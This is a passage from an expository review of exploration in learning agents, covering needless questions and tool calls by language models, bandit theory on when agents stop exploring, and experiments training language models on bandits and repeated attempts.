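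This is an early and fairly subtle case of fixed probing in a language model. Gopher adjusted the number of questions to the expression, whereas copying the examples would have meant asking two every time. But it behaved as if it always had to ask at least one, even though the written instructions covered the case with no unknowns.

Unlike in the navigation and bandit cases, the habit in the Gopher experiment came from ten examples in the prompt. Gopher's weights didn't change, and it received no reward during the experiment. The examples also gave it no reason to avoid a question, because there was no penalty for asking. The experiment shows that a model can carry over a pattern of asking to a case where the answer adds nothing, but it is weaker evidence about strategies that outer training has built into the weights.

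### Later tests of needless questions

More recent language models tend to have the opposite problem. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) made vaguer versions of 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant by removing the purpose or the details. None of the seven models they tested asked a question in response to more than 11% of the vague requests. The researchers suggest that training which rewards direct answers has made models less likely to ask.

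Telling the model to ask questions is a simple remedy, but it can make the model ask whether or not it needs to. With a prompt that encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions roughly as often when the request was complete as when it was vague. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports a similar result with questions about financial tables. One prompt made the model ask before every answer. Another let the model choose, and it asked more often when the question was clear than when it was unclear.

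| Study | Model | Asks when something is missing | Asks when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B, no special prompt | 1.6–2.0% | 1.6% |
| | Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4–47.2% | 42.8% |
| | After training on when and what to ask | 88.4–91.2% | 5.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, told to ask first | 100% | 100% |
| | Prompt that lets it choose | 32.9% | 41.0% |
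| | After training on when and how to ask | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ask-first prompt also made the answers worse. The model scored 0.177 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.312 when it answered directly.

Both trained models asked much more selectively. Li and colleagues used a reward that included a penalty for asking about a clear question and a measure of how useful each question was:

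information gain = log P(correct answer | with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | without it).

A separate model with fixed weights supplies the probabilities. A question like Gopher's request for the value of 6 would gain almost nothing on this measure, because the reply repeats what the expression already contains. But the trained model still asked about a quarter of the clear questions.

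A model that has learned to ask questions by imitation can also ask needless ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model that asks for missing details before a coding agent starts work. After fine-tuning on examples, it often asked redundant questions, and most of its attempts early in reinforcement learning failed a check for redundancy. By the end of training, it averaged 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and the coding agent succeeded about as often with either model.

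### Needless tool calls

Language-model agents also get information by calling tools such as search engines and calculators. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) identified which mathematical problems each model could usually solve unaided, then let the model decide when to use a tool. Four models that had learned tool use through reinforcement learning called the tool almost as often on problems they could already solve (1.42 calls on average) as on harder ones (1.57).

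That looks like fixed probing, but the reward offers another explanation. Zeng and colleagues point out that a call is worth making when

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without) > λ × (extra cost)/R,

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If only the final answer counts, λ is zero, and even a tiny improvement justifies a call. In one such training run, the average rose from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. An agent trained this way may call tools too often for its users while doing exactly what its reward favoured. Its training tasks differ from its later use in the price of a probe, which was free in training.

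To test this, they continued training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 for each call, and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right 90% of the time without a call should then make one only if it raises its accuracy above about 92.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 5.1 rounds of calls per problem to 1.7, and its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty caused much of the overuse.

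Discouraging tool use in the prompt is less precise. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) counted 1,482 calls by Llama-3.3-70B on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls, but also on hard tasks where the models needed the tools. Like the prompts that encouraged questions, they changed how often a model probed but did little to improve its ability to distinguish useful probes from unnecessary ones.

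Sometimes the information being sought doesn't exist. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, mixed ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Across nine models, access to a search tool raised the share of correct answers to ordinary questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable questions, the share of responses that correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search more times, its accuracy on ordinary questions levelled off after about seven searches, but it got steadily worse at recognising unanswerable questions.

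Models differ widely in how often they make needless tool calls. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, gave six models simple questions together with a related tool that couldn't answer them, such as a current-weather lookup for a question about the layers of the atmosphere. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool in 2.4% of trials and Llama 3.3 70B in 76.0%.

Paturi and colleagues also repeated the questions after a turn in which the same tool had been the right choice. Needless calls became less common in all six models, falling to 53.0% for Llama and from 16.0% to 2.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. They should have become more common if the models simply repeated a probe that had just worked. However, these models had only one example to copy, compared with Gopher's ten. Xie and colleagues found that needless searching builds up over the turns of a conversation, so a longer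 run of useful calls might still establish the habit.

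## Why an agent that stops exploring may never find its mistake

An agent that has stopped trying an option gets no results from it, so it may never see evidence that stopping was wrong. An agent that makes a needless tool call does get a result, which may show that the call was useless.

The jackpot problem shows why. Suppose an agent trained where jackpots were so rare that it learned to ignore arm B and always take arm A's 0.5, and it now plays a game in which B is a jackpot. The argument that it will never find out has four premises:

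1. With its weights frozen, the agent chooses each action from its history in the current game, meaning its past actions and what followed them.
2. In training, it came to pull A at the start of a game and after every history consisting only of A's 0.5s.
3. In the new game, A still pays 0.5.
4. Only pulling B would produce a result that differs from training.

The history is empty at the start of both games, so the agent makes the same first move. It then gets the same reward in both, so it makes the same second move, and so on until the game ends.

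The argument also covers agents that choose at random. The probability of a history of t pulls is

P(history) = Πₛ π(aₛ | earlier history) × P(rₛ | aₛ), multiplied over s = 1, …, t,

where π is the probability the agent gives to each action. The two games differ only in what B pays, and that never enters the product if the agent gives B a probability of zero. The agent's own record therefore can't distinguish the games, and neither can a person who reads the record afterwards.

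### Where the argument fails

Updating the weights during the new game helps only if the updates would eventually make the agent try B even in a game where B was a dud. This is because the updates depend on the same history, so they change the agent exactly as they would have in a training game. Roughly this happened to the agent that kept searching left. Its behaviour drifted as its weights changed, which let it escape.

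The argument also fails if the agent can learn about an option without choosing it. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) studies bandits in which every arm's average payout depends on the same unknown number. Every pull gives information about that number, so every policy eventually learns it, and even a greedy agent settles on the best arm. But if the problem also includes an arm whose payout doesn't depend on the number, the agent learns nothing about the number by pulling it. Both the greedy policy and the optimal one may then settle permanently on that arm when another is better.

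With dense feedback, the agent's history differs almost immediately from those it saw in training, but this helps only if the agent responds to the difference. In the dense navigation task, the fixed-weight agents kept walking away from the goal even as their reward fell.

Random actions will eventually produce the missing data. If an agent pulls B by accident once in 1,000 pulls on average, it has a 90% chance of never doing so in a game of 100 pulls, but less than a 1% chance in a game of 5,000. It must then recognise the jackpot and stay with it, which an agent that hardly ever found one in training has had little practice doing.

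A change in rewards can help the agent find its mistake only if it affects an arm the agent still pulls. If A's payout drops to 0.1, the agent has a reason to try other arms, and an agent trained on drifting payouts may have learned to do so. If B improves while A stays the same, the history of an agent that pulls only A is the same as if B had not changed.

### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly which bandits can trap a greedy agent permanently. The agent starts with a list of possible bandits, each specifying an average payout for every arm. After every pull, it finds the bandit on the list that best fits its data and pulls that bandit's best arm.

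A decoy is a game on the list whose best arm pays the same in the true game, even though the true game has a better arm. The dud game is a decoy for the jackpot game. Its best arm, A, pays 0.5 in both games, so an agent that believes it is in the dud game will keep pulling A and getting the reward it expects.

If the true game has a decoy, a greedy agent that starts with one noisy sample of each arm has some chance of pulling the decoy's best arm forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. Slivkins and colleagues note that this chance may be very small. If there is no decoy, regret grows only with the logarithm of time, and the problem is easy enough that any algorithm succeeds if it stops pulling arms it has confidently identified as worse.

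The linked bandits whose payout probabilities add up to 1 have no decoys. Once the agent learns that one arm pays out with probability 0.1, it can infer that the other pays out with probability 0.9. But this result assumes that the true game is on the agent's list of possible games. The ideal learner that settled on an arm with a payout probability of 0.7 when the other arm's was 0.9 was playing a game it had ruled out from the start.

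Decoys are common in less tightly linked bandits. For example, greedy choice fails in almost every game where payouts are a linear function of an arm's features, or where similar arms merely have similar payouts. Variety in the situations an agent faces can prevent this. If a shop serves many kinds of customer, different products look best for different people, so even greedy choices produce data on many products. Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy choice works for linear payouts if the customers are varied enough. According to *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, without sufficiently informative variation any policy must try the worse arm many times, at the same rate as in an ordinary bandit.

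### Too much exploration does leave evidence

The dud game has no decoy. Once B pays nothing, the agent can rule out every game on the list in which B is the better arm. Wrongly trying B therefore gives an agent proof of its mistake, but an agent that wrongly ignores B gets no such proof.

However, the agent may never have seen this kind of proof in training. For example, when the clue in the eleven-armed bandit stops working, the arm it points to usually gives a reward of 1 instead of 5, and outer training never directly shaped the agent's response to that.

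The two mistakes therefore need different fixes. An over-exploring agent already gathers the relevant evidence, so further outer training can teach it to respond to that evidence. If an agent never tries B, further training on its own play won't correct the mistake until something makes it try B.

An over-exploring agent can also get the evidence too late. If it tests B once per game and then returns to A, it learns that B is a dud only after losing the 0.5.

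The loss from one useless test is the same however long the game is, but the losses from testing throughout the game and from ignoring a jackpot both grow with its length. In a game of 1,000 pulls, an agent that pulls a dud on every tenth pull loses 50, and one that ignores a jackpot loses 500.

### Stopping can be optimal and still be wrong

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild showed that a monopolist who doesn't know the demand for a product often faces something like a two-armed bandit, as *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts. Each price is an arm, and the seller learns how well a price works only by charging it. Rothschild also showed that a seller can follow the optimal policy and still never learn which price is best.

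Brezzi and Lai (2000) generalised this to bandits with many arms in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, where "endogenous data" means data that depend on the agent's own choices. In a passage quoted in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), they describe the result as a proof that optimal learning is incomplete when later rewards are discounted, meaning that they count for less. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, call it well known that with independent arms and discounting, a decision maker always has some chance of settling on a worse arm even when acting optimally.

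For example, a seller can charge a low price or a high price. At the low price every customer buys, and the seller makes 0.5 per customer. At the high price the seller makes 1 from each customer who buys. The share who buy is either 70% or 30%, and the seller considers both equally likely. The seller values a reward one customer later at β times the same reward now.

Each sale at the high price multiplies the odds that it is the better price by 7/3, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. The optimal policy is to charge the high price until refusals outnumber sales by some number k, then switch to the low price permanently. If 70% of customers would in fact buy, the chance that refusals ever get that far ahead is (3/7)ᵏ. These are calculated values:

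| Discount factor β | Best k | Chance of giving up on a good high price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% |

The seller with β = 0.9 has correct beliefs and makes no errors of reasoning, yet still abandons the high price in 18% of the cases where it is better. Another test would cost more, on average, than the seller expects to gain from it.

So an agent that settles on a bad option may have trained perfectly on exactly these tasks and been unlucky, rather than carried over an unsuitable strategy. Suppose the seller moves to a market where the high price is always good. The seller will still give up on it in 18% of cases, although someone who knew the new market never would. Each failed run looks like a failed run in the old market. To detect the mismatch, an experimenter needs to know how often each price is good in both markets, and to compare the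 agent's average earnings in the new market with the best possible average there.

More patience makes these mistakes rarer. For bandits with a finite set of possible payouts, *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves, under an assumption about the problem, that the optimal agent's average discounted payoff approaches what it would earn with full information as the discount factor β approaches 1. At the other extreme, people each choose what looks best for themselves and ignore what others could learn from their experience. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) shows that their combined regret can then grow in proportion to time, even if their beliefs are correct.

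### An agent that expects disaster

With an extreme enough prior, even an ideal agent won't explore at all. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives each a prior weight, updates the weights from experience and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

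Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as "always pull arm A", and construct what they call a dogmatic prior for it. Most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The rest goes to an ordinary mixture of environments. If ε is a small positive number, the weights are

1/(1 + ε) for the punishing environment and ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary mixture.

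Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a deviation can be worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the agent expects more than ε from following the policy, it never deviates. With ε = 0.01, an agent on an arm that reliably gives a reward of 0.02 won't try another arm, even if that arm would give 1 every time.

Experience doesn't weaken this belief while the agent follows the policy, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so their weights stay in the same ratio. This is the indistinguishable-history argument applied to an agent's beliefs. The agent may perfectly predict the results of the actions it takes and still be wrong about every action it avoids.

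The theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will keep following the policy once the policy's expected reward falls to ε or below, because the agent then has little to lose by deviating. However, Leike and Hutter also show that the Bayes-optimal policy eventually performs as well as possible if the agent considers only environments where it can always recover from a mistake and its effective horizon grows without limit.

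The result applies to Bayesian agents in general if someone can choose their prior freely. It shows that reasoning correctly from a prior doesn't guarantee exploration. Leike and Hutter built their prior to show what can go wrong, and they call the machine behind it unnatural, so the theorem isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such beliefs.

### The price of never stopping

An agent is guaranteed to eventually find the better of two arms only if it never completely stops trying either one. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) proves a version of this for a safe arm and a risky arm. Under its conditions, the agent learns the truth about the risky arm in the limit if and only if it spends unlimited time on that arm.

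The reward lost to exploration depends on how the rule spaces out its tests. Suppose the agent knows that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, while arm B gives 1 with probability 0.3. UCB tries B whenever its bonus, √(α log t / n), exceeds the 0.3 difference between the averages, where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of B. With α = 2, it pulls B about 154 times in 1,000 pulls and about 307 times in a million. The number of pulls of B grows with log t, so squaring the length of the game only doubles it.

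An agent that pulls B at random 5% of the time also keeps checking, but its probes never become less frequent. Another old rule, which Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952, stays with an arm after a success and switches after a failure. It too learns which arm is better but keeps pulling the worse one at a regular rate. The approximate regret is:

| Rule | 1,000 pulls | 1,000,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
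| UCB with α = 2 | 46 | 92 |
| Random pull of B 5% of the time | 15 | 15,000 |
| Stay after success, switch after failure | 109 | 109,000 |

Constant random exploration produces less regret than UCB in the short game and far more in the long one. Its regret grows linearly, like that of an agent stuck on the worse arm, but much more slowly. An agent stuck on B would accumulate a regret of 300,000 over a million pulls.

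Rules with long-run guarantees can still have high regret over a realistic horizon. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* compares rules over games of up to 2,400 pulls. UCB with α = 1 or 2 had five to ten times the regret of the Bayes-optimal policy. With α tuned to 0.18, below the range the theory covers, it still had about twice the optimal policy's regret. UCB explored too much, whereas greedy rules did badly because they explored too little and often stuck to the worse arm.

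A trained network has no such guarantee unless outer training happened to produce one, and training on games of 100 pulls does nothing in particular to make it keep checking after 10,000. Forcing it to take random actions may not help when the agent has to travel, because single random actions may not reach the missing evidence. If reaching the reward takes ten random steps in the same direction, and the agent moves at random 10% of the time in one of four directions, the chance of making the trip in any given ten steps is about 1 in 10¹⁶.

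### When a probe can't be undone

Guarantees for bandit algorithms depend on a bad pull leaving the arms unchanged. In an environment with traps, an agent that tries everything may do something it can't recover from.

Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that adds extra exploration to a Bayesian agent. In every computable environment and with any prior, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position approaches zero when averaged over time. To achieve this, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap where every action gives zero reward still meets it.

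In the jackpot problem, exploring is worth much less if a bad B arm ends the game instead of wasting one pull. Trying B first then earns H with probability q and nothing otherwise, while staying with A earns 0.5H. Trying B is therefore worthwhile only if q is above 1/2, however long the game is. If a bad B arm wastes only one pull, the threshold is about 1% when H is 100.

An agent trained on the version with traps, where 40% of games have jackpots, should therefore never try B. If a designer later removes the traps, trying B first would raise the agent's average earnings in a 100-pull game from 50 to 69.7. Arm A still gives 0.5 on every pull, so the agent gets no sign that B has become safe to try.

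## Language models trained to explore

A network that starts from random weights gets its exploration strategy entirely from outer training, but a pretrained language model already has tendencies before it is trained to explore. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) and *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) found that these tendencies are largely greedy. Without careful prompting or further training, the models tended to keep choosing whichever option had given the best rewards so far. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on bandits and examined both how they explored and how much reward they collected.

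### Four ways to train on a 50-pull bandit

The experiments used two sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and bandits with five arms and 50 pulls. Before each pull, the model received the number of times it had pulled each arm and each arm's average reward. It then reasoned in writing and named an arm.

Each model trained on either Gaussian or Bernoulli bandits. In a Gaussian bandit, the arms' mean rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual rewards vary around an arm's mean with the same standard deviation. In a Bernoulli bandit, each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 can be anything from 0 to 1.

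Chen and colleagues compared four training signals:

- **Payouts.** The model learns by reinforcement from the bandit's own noisy rewards.
- **Regret-based reward.** Each pull earns (μ(a) − μ_min)/(μ* − μ_min), which is 1 for the best arm and 0 for the worst. The experimenters know the true averages, so they can leave luck out of the reward.
- **UCB matching.** A pull earns 1 if UCB would have chosen the same arm from the same record, and 0 otherwise.
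- **Supervised examples.** The model learns to copy about 32,000 worked examples, each of which calculates UCB's value for every arm and picks the highest.

With UCB matching, training scores each pull separately and gives no credit for later rewards. The model therefore doesn't have to learn the value of an exploratory pull, because UCB's formula already determines it.

### Better averages and more stuck games

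The experimenters tested the models on 64 new games of 300 pulls, six times the training length. They also counted suffix failures, which are runs in which the agent never again picks the best arm after a given step. These are the results for the 7B model trained and tested on Gaussian bandits:

| Player | Average reward per pull | Share of pulls on the best arm | Suffix failures from step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
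| 7B model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on payouts | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Trained on regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| Trained on supervised examples | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

All four training signals made the model much better at the task, even in games far longer than those it trained on. The model trained to match UCB picked the best arm more often than UCB itself. But in some games it stopped choosing the best arm altogether, which the untrained model never did.

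The 9.4% is six of 64 games, compared with three for UCB and sixteen for the greedy rule. The three-game difference from UCB could easily be luck, but the difference from the untrained model is less likely to be. If both models were equally likely to get stuck, all six failures would come from the same model only about 3% of the time.

Despite its zero, the untrained model explored too much. It chose the arm with the best average so far on only 65% of pulls, so it kept returning to poor arms throughout the game. In this task, over-exploring lost it more reward than the trained models lost by sometimes stopping their exploration too early. Before training, the model chose the best arm on a middling share of pulls in most games, but afterwards it tended to choose it either almost always or very rarely in a given game.

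Training didn't always increase suffix failures. The 3B model started much greedier than the 7B model and got stuck in eight of its 64 games. After training to match UCB, it got stuck in eleven, but its share of pulls on the best arm rose from 32.7% to 71.2%. After training with the regret-based reward, it got stuck in one game, but the share rose only to 56.9%.

### The formula the model wrote

The model's written reasoning helps explain the stuck games. In the version of UCB used in training, an arm's bonus was C × √(log t / n) with C = 0.5, where t counts all pulls and n counts the pulls of that arm. The 7B model trained to match it on Gaussian bandits came to write a different formula for an arm's value in 98% of its responses:

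average so far + C × √(log(n + 1) / n).

This formula doesn't contain t, so a neglected arm's bonus stays the same until the agent pulls that arm again, instead of growing as UCB's does. For an arm pulled twice, with C = 0.5 in both formulas, the bonuses are:

| Step | UCB's bonus | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.84 | 0.37 |

Suppose a game has two arms. The first has settled at an average of 1.0, and the second averaged 0.3 on its only two pulls. UCB tries the second arm again around step 150. Under the learned formula, the second arm's value stays at 0.67, so the agent never returns to it unless the first arm's average falls. The second arm may well be the better one. If its true average is 1.5, there is an 11% chance that its results on two pulls will be low enough for an agent using the learned formula to drop it permanently.

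UCB can also have suffix failures in a 300-pull game, because the count includes games in which it would have returned to the best arm if play had continued. The learned formula, however, can fail to return no matter how long the game runs.

The model didn't follow its own formula exactly. In one response that Chen and colleagues reproduce, it set C to 1 and gave an arm with two pulls a bonus of 0.549 instead of 0.741, because it left out the square root. When it didn't choose the arm that the formula ranked highest, it picked the one with the highest average more than 86% of the time. The model trained to match UCB on Bernoulli bandits wrote another formula, with a bonus of C/√n, which doesn't grow with time either.

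### Why a copy of UCB became greedier than UCB

Chen and colleagues blame two features of the training. The first is that exploration is rare in the behaviour the model learns from. In the first 50 pulls, UCB picks the arm with the best average so far 83% of the time. A model that always picked that arm would therefore earn most of the reward for matching UCB, and it could learn more from only about one pull in six.

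The second is credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a response earned the reward. Early in training, the model sometimes wrote the correct formula but miscalculated the logarithms and square roots. If it then named the wrong arm, it earned nothing, and training made the whole response less likely, including the correct formula.

The short training games may also have contributed, but the experiment didn't test this. Between steps 21 and 50, UCB's bonus for an arm pulled twice grows only from 0.62 to 0.70, so a bonus that never grows loses little reward in training. The difference matters mainly in longer games. Training one model on 50-pull games and another on 300-pull games, with everything else the same, would test this hypothesis.

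Training on short games does not by itself force a model to drop t. The supervised model trained on games of the same length, but its worked examples contained the correct formula, and it kept using that formula. Even so, its calculation errors jumped at step 51, the first step beyond its training length. The longer horizon clearly affected the model's arithmetic, but not its choice of strategy.

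The models trained on payouts or regret had an effective horizon even shorter than 50 pulls. Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.95 per pull, so a reward 20 pulls away counted for 36% of its value.

### Other kinds of bandit

The trained models also did well on some bandits they hadn't trained on. Those trained on five-armed Gaussian bandits did better than the untrained model on ten-armed ones, and training on either Gaussian or Bernoulli bandits helped on the other kind. Models trained on payouts or regret transferred less reliably between the two kinds and did worse in their worst games.

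The supervised model trained on Bernoulli bandits failed on every Gaussian one. It had never seen a negative reward in training, and it made mistakes when adding negative numbers. In a Gaussian test with noisier rewards, it also calculated which arm was best and then chose a different one 78% of the time. Raising every arm's average reward by 1, which made negative rewards rarer, reduced this to 44%. So a model can do badly on new rewards because of its arithmetic, even if the exploration rule it learned would still work.

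The models still did well when the noise increased and the arms' averages spread out to match, but they did badly when the noise increased and the averages stayed between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues attribute this exploration problem to a greedy bias that the models learned at low noise.

To separate two averages by two standard errors, an agent needs roughly 8σ²/Δ² pulls of each arm, where σ² is the variance of the rewards and Δ is the gap between the averages. In training, a gap of 1 with a variance of 1 requires 8 pulls per arm. A gap of 0.3 with a variance of 3 requires about 267, too many to give even two arms in a 300-pull game. Any rule would struggle in that game, but one that drops an arm after two bad pulls is especially unsuitable.

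### Training across several attempts

In the bandit experiments, one game was one task. Jiang and colleagues instead trained models on repeated attempts at the same task, using the weighting of later rewards described earlier. Their method, LaMer, appeared in Jiang and colleagues' paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
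2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. It starts again from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in its input.
4. After up to three attempts, training updates the weights. Actions get credit for success in later attempts, and reflections get credit for the reward in the next one.

Because the task stays the same, a failed attempt can be useful. In Minesweeper, for example, opening a mine ends the attempt but reveals a cell to avoid next time.

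The experimenters compared LaMer with four ordinary reinforcement learning methods that train on separate attempts. All five methods used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and the same number of attempts per training update. The table gives success rates for LaMer and the best of the other four.

| Task | Training | Within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Separate attempts | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
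| | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | Separate attempts | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the web shop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as we would expect from an agent that gives up some early success for information. LaMer is therefore the worse choice for a user who allows only one attempt.

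In Sokoban, the player can see the whole board, so the gain probably comes from learning from mistakes rather than discovering hidden information. When Jiang and colleagues gave the model its earlier attempts without the reflections, its Sokoban score fell to 34.8%, below that of ordinary training. With only the reflections, it scored slightly higher in Sokoban than with both, and it reached 80.5% in Minesweeper.

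Both agents scored lower when Sokoban had more boxes or Minesweeper had more mines than in training, but LaMer still led by 10 points at the hardest Sokoban level and by 5 at the hardest Minesweeper level.

The test on unfamiliar tasks used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Both agents trained on four kinds of chore and were then tested on two new ones. LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved placing two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. LaMer was also better on the familiar chores, by 11 points on average, so part of its lead on the new ones is general skill. But that lead was larger, averaging about 19 points.

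Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested transfer between more dissimilar tasks. They trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, with three attempts at each task, and tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. For an 8-billion-parameter model, success on the third attempt was:

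| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Separate attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

The Mastermind result is stronger evidence than the maze result that the model learned something about using earlier attempts. Ordinary training on the same five games made the model slightly worse at Mastermind, while training across attempts more than doubled its success. In the maze, ordinary training accounted for most of the gain. After a failed first attempt, the untrained model reached 1.6 new squares on its second, compared with 4.1 for the model with ordinary training and 4.7 for the model trained across attempts. A 14-billion-parameter version trained across attempts matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 on both games.

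Whether this kind of training teaches exploration may depend on the tasks. *Connect the Dots* (2026) warns that if a model can earn the maximum reward on each task from scratch, training across tasks may turn into ordinary training on one task at a time. The model's earlier experience would then add nothing to its reward.

Lin and colleagues' models and LaMer both had three attempts in training and three in the main tests. The results show that a learned habit of trying, failing and adjusting can carry over to new tasks, but not how the agents would divide their effort across ten attempts.

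### Stronger models without this training

More capable models don't automatically explore well. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) introduces three search tasks with traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find early. In one task, the model searches a tree with hidden rewards. Some branches start with high rewards that barely improve, while the best rewards are on branches that start low. The score is the best reward found within a fixed number of queries, so a bad query uses up one query but doesn't lower the score.

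GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum with 36 queries and 77% with 60. A few lines of code that chose branches at random, with a preference for promising ones, reached 94% and 97%. The small Qwen3-4B also did better than GPT-5, at 75% and 95%. GPT-5 ran without its reasoning mode, but reasoning may not have helped, since GPT-5 mini's score fell from 67% to 53% with reasoning switched on.

JafariRaviz and colleagues got better results when they split a single run's queries among several independent runs and kept the best answer. They prove that splitting can't beat an optimal single run in these tasks, so the gain means the single runs were far from optimal. It also fits the idea that models stick too closely to whatever they find first.

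Other experiments also found early commitment. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a job. In most runs it settled on one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that raising the randomness of a model's output changes how its choices look but not its underlying rigid strategy.

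A model may also stop exploring because it relies on the options' names. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the arms helpful or misleading names. With five arms and nine turns, Qwen3-32B tried 1.1 arms on average under both kinds of names, but its normalized regret rose from 0.06 with helpful names to 0.97 with misleading ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried about three arms in each case, and its regret rose less, from 0.09 to 0.60.

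A model's stated intention to explore is weak evidence that it will. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared what models wrote in their reasoning with the experiments they then proposed. It found almost no relation between a reasoning model's stated intention to explore and how new or rare its choices were. The relation became positive when the model had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

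The strongest evidence that language models can explore comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). *Schema* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a program that reproduces what it has seen of the game, then uses the program to plan. With Anthropic's Fable 5, the system completed all 25 public games in fewer actions than the human baseline, and used 57% as many overall. In the benchmark's basic set-up, without such tools, models whose training data predate the games scored at most 30%. A capable model can therefore explore efficiently when the surrounding system helps it track what it has learned and plan what to try next.

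### Searching too long and too briefly

Most of these failures involve too little exploration, but the same models can also search for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes stopped working and returned irrelevant text. Each agent had eight actions and could answer from memory at any time.

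The models whose judgments the experimenters recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the experimenters forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

To test what makes an agent stop searching, which search length alone can't show, Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step after two kinds of history. In the first, every result so far had looked useless, while in the second, the latest result looked useless but an earlier one had looked useful. An agent that responds to accumulating evidence of a broken tool should stop more often after the first kind. None of the four open models did so unaided.

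Stating the budget got the smaller models to answer, but mostly on their last action. When the experimenters doubled the budget from eight actions to sixteen, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer and were no more accurate. They timed their answers by the deadline, as in the earlier experiments on stated time limits, rather than by the evidence.

Reinforcement learning on search tasks didn't solve the problem either. Search-R1, an agent trained this way, made both mistakes. When its tool was broken, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole budget on 45%. At any given step, it was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures.

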